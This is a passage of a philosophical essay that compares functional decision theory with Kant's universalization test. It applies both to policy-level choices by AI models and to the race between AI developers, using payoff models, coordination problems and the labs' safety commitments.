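Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call their theory functional decision theory (FDT). Its most popular rival, causal decision theory, compares the effects of each available act. FDT treats a decision as the output of a procedure that, like a mathematical function, takes in a situation and returns a choice. An FDT agent asks, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts it in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* (2026), "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" A twin, or somebody trying to predict you, may be running the same procedure, so if you suppose that it gives a different output, you have to suppose that it does so everywhere it runs. An FDT agent therefore cooperates with an exact twin.

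Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case shows that the other person needn't be a twin. You are dying in the desert without money. A selfish driver will take you to town if he believes you will pay him $100 when you get there, and he is good at telling who means it. Once you are in town, paying can't affect the rescue, so causal decision theory recommends keeping the money. The driver sees that you would reason this way, so he leaves you in the desert. FDT compares the two possible outputs for someone who has reached town and owes the driver $100. If the output is to pay, the driver foresees it and you live, $100 poorer, but if it is to refuse, he foresees that and you die. FDT therefore recommends paying, even though the driver can do nothing to you by then.

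Paying can be the better policy even if the driver reads people only slightly better than chance. Suppose he reads them correctly with probability q, and you value your life at $1 million. A policy of paying is worth q × $999,900 and a policy of refusing is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000, so paying is better once q exceeds 0.500025. If q is exactly one half, the driver is guessing, so his decision has no connection with your decision procedure, and under FDT you should keep the $100.

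This is an example of policy-level reasoning, which means choosing the best general rule for responding to a type of situation and then following it in the case at hand. This becomes awkward when you are already in the situation and following the rule now leaves you worse off.

### Schwarz's objections

Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, focuses on one of those moments. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. He is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and you will certainly never face such a choice again. According to Schwarz, FDT tells you to refuse, because he probably wouldn't have threatened someone who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the threat has already arrived and avoiding it isn't among your options.

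The example works only if the blackmailer almost never threatens someone who would refuse. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, and he threatens one in a thousand of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $100 on average, while a policy of paying costs at most $1, so paying should be the right choice under FDT. Refusing becomes the better policy only if he makes this mistake less than about once in 100,000 cases. If he demands $50,000, refusing can be the better policy even if he misjudges people fairly often, and it seems more sensible there. Still, FDT does require you to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar if the blackmailer is accurate enough, and many people will agree with Schwarz about that.

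Supporters of FDT reply that its followers end up better off. Schwarz answers that this depends on how you measure it. FDT agents receive fewer threats, but among people who have been threatened, those who pay do better than those who refuse. And an environment that punished FDT agents for being FDT agents would favor some other theory. A commenter objected that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect and rare if he is only good. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to judge theories by their results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and admits that he can't prove this test is the right one.

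A LessWrong user called dxu made a more ambitious reply, arguing that when you imagine facing the blackmailer, you may be only the hypothetical person whose reaction he is working out, and your decision helps determine whether he ever threatens a real person. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, which seems right for anyone who is actually holding the letter. dxu's argument works better as advice on what sort of person to be before any letter comes, as Schwarz largely concedes.

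In another of his cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells you to have children. This is stranger than the hitchhiker case, where the hitchhiker pays because the driver was predicting his choice. Your father wasn't predicting anyone, and you would be making yourself miserable for the sake of a decision he made before you were born.

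Schwarz also has a technical objection, which may be the most serious. If FDT recommends paying, then supposing that it recommends refusing is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 49. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent needs some other way to work out what would happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave this as an open question. It is also unclear how much else has to change along with the supposed output, such as whether a different answer about blackmail means a different answer about promises. Until that is settled, no one can tell which other people are running "the same" procedure, much as no one can apply Kant's test until they have settled which maxim the restaurant owner is acting on.

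Schwarz would rather change what people care about. A causal decision theorist who cares as much about her twin as about herself will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and a proud one will expose a blackmailer however much he suffers for it. By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker who hates breaking promises will pay the driver. Schwarz's approach is probably closer to how decent people behave, but it gives someone who doesn't already care about keeping his word no reason to pay.

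### The murderer at the door

In a notorious example from Kant, a murderer asks you where your friend is hiding, and Kant says that you may not lie. Alexander, in his Slate Star Codex post, tries to make sense of this by looking at what happens when people know your policy. If everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop asking, which would do little harm. He therefore turns to a prisoner of war whose captors want to kill his general. They will destroy the capital with a nuclear weapon unless he marks her headquarters on a map, in which case they will fire a missile at the headquarters instead. If he marked an empty warehouse and they believed him, nobody would die. But if captors knew that prisoners always lied, they wouldn't ask, and they would destroy the city. Alexander takes Kant to be forbidding acts that make such mutually beneficial bargains impossible, and he compares the lying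 prisoner to a hitchhiker who runs off without paying.

This interpretation is appealing, but it doesn't justify telling the truth at the door, because the murderer isn't offering you or your friend a bargain. If he knows that people in your position lie, he loses a source of information, and your friend is no worse off.

Even the prisoner's case depends on what the captors would do if they expected no help. If they would bomb the city anyway, a reputation for honest answers saves it. If they thought of bombing the city only to make prisoners talk, they are blackmailers, and prisoners with a reputation for talking will get more threats of this kind. An FDT agent would treat the two cases differently, as he does with the driver and the blackmailer, but Kant's rule forbids lying in both.

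Kant's test supposes that everyone acts on your maxim, whether or not anyone else would, so it doesn't depend on anyone being able to read your intentions. Functional decision theory (FDT) counts only the people whose choices depend on the same reasoning as yours, either because they reason that way themselves or because they are predicting you. If a lender is gullible and a borrower's lie is no guide to what other borrowers will do, FDT doesn't rule out getting the money by a false promise, but Kant would still condemn the borrower.

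FDT may also allow the tram passenger to skip the fare. Suppose that a ticket costs $3 and that each unpaid fare makes the service worse for him by a hundredth of a cent. If he is selfish, then under FDT he should pay only if the choices of at least 30,000 passengers, including his own, vary together. Many of the others pay out of habit or because they fear inspectors, and they will keep paying whatever he decides.

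FDT also serves whatever goals the agent has. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a suspect and her clone each get one year in prison if they both keep silent and five years if they both confess. FDT recommends keeping silent, and would recommend the same if they had committed a murder and were planning another.

### A thousand people with the same question

It is usually hard to know how many other people are reasoning the same way you are, but the same AI model may answer the same message from a great many users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, points out that this makes Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices". It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and to look for the best way of responding to all of them.

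In one of their examples, people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of the 1,000 are probably curious or trying to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas. Askell and colleagues add that some tasks are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the help, while others are fine even if most people asking mean harm.

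Mowshowitz, who is convinced that FDT is correct, regrets that the constitution never explicitly discusses it. The exercise doesn't depend on FDT, though. A causal decision theorist could also recommend it, because a developer who trains a model to respond in a certain way helps to cause all 1,000 replies.

Thinking about a policy for all users often gives the same answer as thinking about one reply. If one user in 1,000 would do harm H and each of the others would gain b, answering everyone is worthwhile when 999b is greater than H. A model considering a single reply to a stranger, with a one-in-1,000 chance that he is the dangerous one, would make the same comparison. Thinking about policies matters when the replies affect one another, as when a user splits a harmful task into pieces that each look innocent.

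Policy-level reasoning matters for honesty too. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes. This is partly because Claude talks to so many people that lies which seem harmless one at a time could badly damage trust in it. Kant's borrower had to imagine a world where everyone made his false promise. If a widely used model told white lies as a matter of policy, people would soon learn to ignore its compliments.

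## The test applied to the race between AI developers

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept developing AI. A common justification is that if they don't, someone less careful will. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, describes in Time the worry that a cautious lab that pauses could leave everyone's fate to a careless competitor.

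A developer's maxim might be "I will build powerful AI as fast as I can, when a less careful developer would otherwise get there first, in order to have a lead that I can spend on safety." If every developer acts on this maxim, each believing itself the careful one, they all race. A developer can then stop for six months of testing and stay in front only if it is more than six months ahead, and probably none is. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, the maxim fails because universal adoption would defeat its purpose, much as a borrower who falsely promises to repay couldn't get a loan if everyone made such promises. A developer that wants only for the winner to be careful might avoid this problem, because it can will that everyone race and still hope to win, though it would have little time to be careful.

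If every developer raced, the results would be bad whether or not anyone's will contradicted itself. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a race rewards speed over caution. They also argue that believing in a race can create one, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more.

It is harder to say whether developers choose alike. On September 12, 2026, the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This isn't clear evidence of superrationality, because the companies could read one another's announcements, while Hofstadter's players couldn't communicate. Developers also affect each other through ordinary cause and effect. Arbel and Tokson point out that when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed competitors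 that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. A developer should take effects like these into account whether or not it accepts FDT.

Kant, Singer and Hofstadter use universalization explicitly, but most arguments about the AI race only share its structure. Grace argues from each developer's own interest, and Arbel and Tokson argue from costs and benefits. All three ask what happens when rivals reason the same way, but their conclusions don't depend on whether a maxim could serve as a law for everyone.

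### "But we really are more careful"

The developers' best reply is that the maxim applies only to those who really are more careful. Suppose that is true of one developer in four. If everyone followed the maxim, that developer would race and the other three would stay out. Being more careful is the whole reason for racing, so this condition isn't a trick of wording like the wet Tuesday in the borrower's maxim.

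But a developer can act only on its own opinion of how careful it is. Suppose one of four developers is the most careful and knows it, and each of the other three has a 20% chance of wrongly believing the same of itself. If their mistakes are independent, the most careful developer has only a 51% chance of racing alone. If each of the three has a 50% chance of being wrong, that falls to 12.5%.

A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals may well be mistaken, because the belief is flattering and gives the company a reason to do what it already wanted to do. OpenAI's Charter states that the company must be "on the cutting edge" to address the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) effectively, where AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic,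 whose founders quit OpenAI, has long positioned itself as the more responsible company. The two companies can't both be the more careful one. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because he bets he can do it more carefully than someone else would.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. This defense doesn't depend on winning the race. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Everyone could adopt this maxim, and it would work better if they did. But Amodei concedes that it works best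 for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

Developers can also say that stopping alone changes little. That may be true, but every developer can say it, and Ewing's taxpayer had the same excuse. The argument is more persuasive as a point about strategy, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the companies that continue. How much this matters depends on how much developers gain from racing.

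### What racing pays

Suppose you and another developer each choose between going slowly and racing. The table gives invented payoffs, yours first, for a race without shared danger and a race with it.

| You and your rival | No shared danger | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| You race, rival slows | 8, 0 | 5, 0 |
| You slow, rival races | 0, 8 | 0, 5 |
| Both race | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 |

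Without shared danger, a developer gets 8 instead of 6 by racing against a slow rival, and 3 instead of 0 by racing against a fast one. Racing is better either way, so both developers race and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by both going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish developer would slow down only if it thought the chance of its rival making the same choice was above about 73%.

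Now suppose that a lone racer has a three-in-eight chance of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing, and that two racers have a one-in-two chance. The lone racer's expected payoff falls from 8 to 5, and each developer's expected payoff from a joint race falls from 3 to 1.5. If your rival slows, you now do better by slowing too, which gets you 6 rather than 5, but you still do better by racing if your rival races. Each developer therefore needs only enough assurance that the other will slow, not generosity or a shared decision procedure. If q is the probability that your rival will go slowly whatever you do, slowing is worth 6q and racing is worth 5q + 1.5(1 − q), so slowing is better once q exceeds 60%.

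In this example, a disaster is no worse for you than coming second. If it is much worse, joining the race can be a mistake even when your rival is already racing, because a second racer raises the chance of disaster from three in eight to one in two. With these numbers, joining is a mistake if you would lose more than 12 in a disaster.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses similar games to argue that AI need not be an arms race. Two players each have 10 units and can spend 1 to build. In an ordinary arms race, a lone builder takes everything the other has, so both build. In what Grace calls the suicide race, any building destroys everything, so neither player has a reason to build, whatever the other does. In the third game, building has a 50% chance of causing disaster. If only one player builds, the builder loses 1 on average and the other loses 10. If both build, they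 lose 6 each on average, and if neither builds, they lose nothing. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

With Grace's payoffs, each developer does best by matching the other's choice only when the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. That is well above the 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity that she reports as the median estimate in surveys of machine learning researchers. But she warns that her numbers are made up, and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If each player lost 1,000 units in a disaster instead of 10, abstaining would be the best response to abstaining at any risk above about 0.9%, so the argument depends on how bad the disaster would be for the developer as well as how likely it is.

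It also explains why the fact that companies are racing doesn't settle whether they have reason to. On her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are hurrying is a poor reason for a city to bring in a horse.

### The case that rivals won't stop

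Someone can accept all this and still race, because in the game with shared danger, racing is the best response to a rival that will race regardless. Many people in American politics think China is such a rival. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's worry that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Amodei wants to slow down but thinks stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Grace's friends argued to her that even if racing will probably end in death, it matters who wins because so much is at stake in the happier outcomes.

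Arbel and Tokson answer that the race has no finish line. Rivals copy what the leader discovers, so a lead is brief, and when one developer speeds up, the others do too. They allow that AI able to improve itself might make a lead last, but in May 2026 they doubted that its gains would compound fast enough. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If that continues, a few months' lead could be worth more than Arbel and Tokson think.

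Faster self-improvement would also leave less time to fix problems. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that people who treat AI as a normal technology have little reason to fear coming second, while the scenarios in which coming second is a catastrophe are also those in which alignment matters most. If cooperation failed, he would want developers who knew how to align AI to win, but he wrote that nobody knew how. So the case for racing requires both a rival that won't stop and a reason to think winning would make the outcome safer.

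### Stop alone, or stop together?

A developer that rejects "race if you are the more careful" could adopt the maxim "stop, whatever the others do". Everyone could will this as a law, and if both developers in the example followed it, each would get 6. The maxim does much worse if only one follows it, because the developer that stops gets nothing and the other gets 8, or 5 if the danger is shared. Strict pacifism has the same difficulty in a world with murderers.

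In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes only to slow down, even though he needs to stop. Stopping is good advice for a driver alone on the road, but the analogy doesn't address the developers' claim that if they stop, someone else will drive everybody over the edge.

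One of Grace's models does address it. Each developer divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of your safety work also benefits your rival. Your rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre. Putting all your effort into safety reduces your chance of winning from 50% to zero, yet it is still your best choice, because it gets your rival halfway to full safety. Grace says her models are flawed and that the answer is sensitive to the numbers. This one depends heavily on the rival using your safety work, which a reckless rival might not bother to do. It also describes a developer that stops racing but keeps working on safety, so a company that shut down would not have the same effect.

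The more popular alternative is a conditional maxim, "stop if the others verifiably stop". It protects a careful developer from being exploited, and if everyone followed it, they might all stop. But they might also all race, because if nobody has stopped, the condition hasn't been met and nobody is breaking the rule.

The philosopher Donald Regan explains this kind of failure in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units of good; if neither does, it is worth 6; and if only one does, it is worth nothing. If neither pushes, both satisfy act-consequentialism, like the students who all crossed the lawn, but the result is worth 4 units less than they could have achieved. Telling each of them to push if and only if the other pushes doesn't help, because they also follow that rule when neither pushes.

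Two racing developers are in the same position. Each can truthfully say that it would stop if the other did. Asking what would happen if everyone acted on their maxim gives two answers, 6 each if both stop or 1.5 each if both race, and the maxim doesn't favor either. The problem gets worse with more developers, because if one of five races, the other four have no duty to stop. Requiring verification adds a timing problem, since no developer will stop if each waits to see that the others have stopped first.

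Regan concludes that a theory cannot guarantee the best joint result if it only tells people which acts to perform. People also have to find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan that group can carry out, given how everyone outside it will behave. For AI developers, this would mean letting inspectors in, agreeing on a date to stop and deciding together how to deal with anyone who refuses.

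Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes something closer to this for countries. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. The plan is still conditional, but it requires one country to go first. The United States would lose some of its lead if China didn't respond, but Lifland thinks that lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety requires.

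### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. Unlike a promise to stop if the others stop, this one lets the rival continue, with help. If every developer made the same promise and kept it, the front-runner could take its time. But each would have to accept that a competitor was value-aligned, and companies that see themselves as the careful ones may never accept that.

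It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out newer principles without the clause. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, writes only that he expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

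Some AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous, have made those precautions depend partly on what other developers do. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every developer has a clause like these, one developer's careless release can allow all the others to relax their precautions.

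The proposals of September 2026 were more cooperative. Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in saying that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that their proposals depend on collaboration and, to some extent, regulation. Amodei's plan has three steps. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, giving outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its promises. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for a conditional maxim, because without them it would be hard to verify that the condition had been met.

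In November, Anthropic went a little further alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future AI more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on all developers. The difference between 14 days and 60 is what one would expect from a company willing to slow down much more if its rivals have to as well. Amodei's one promise that doesn't mention rivals is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

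Governments have also started to collect promises from AI developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Paris Call followed on November 9. In its text, available on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to having ways to shut down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use. They also agree to disclose known risks and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation.

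The signatories of the Paris Call promised to be able to stop and to share some of the information that a later agreement would need, but none promised to stop if the others did. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, so even a strict promise to stop when everyone else stops would not yet require the companies that signed to stop.
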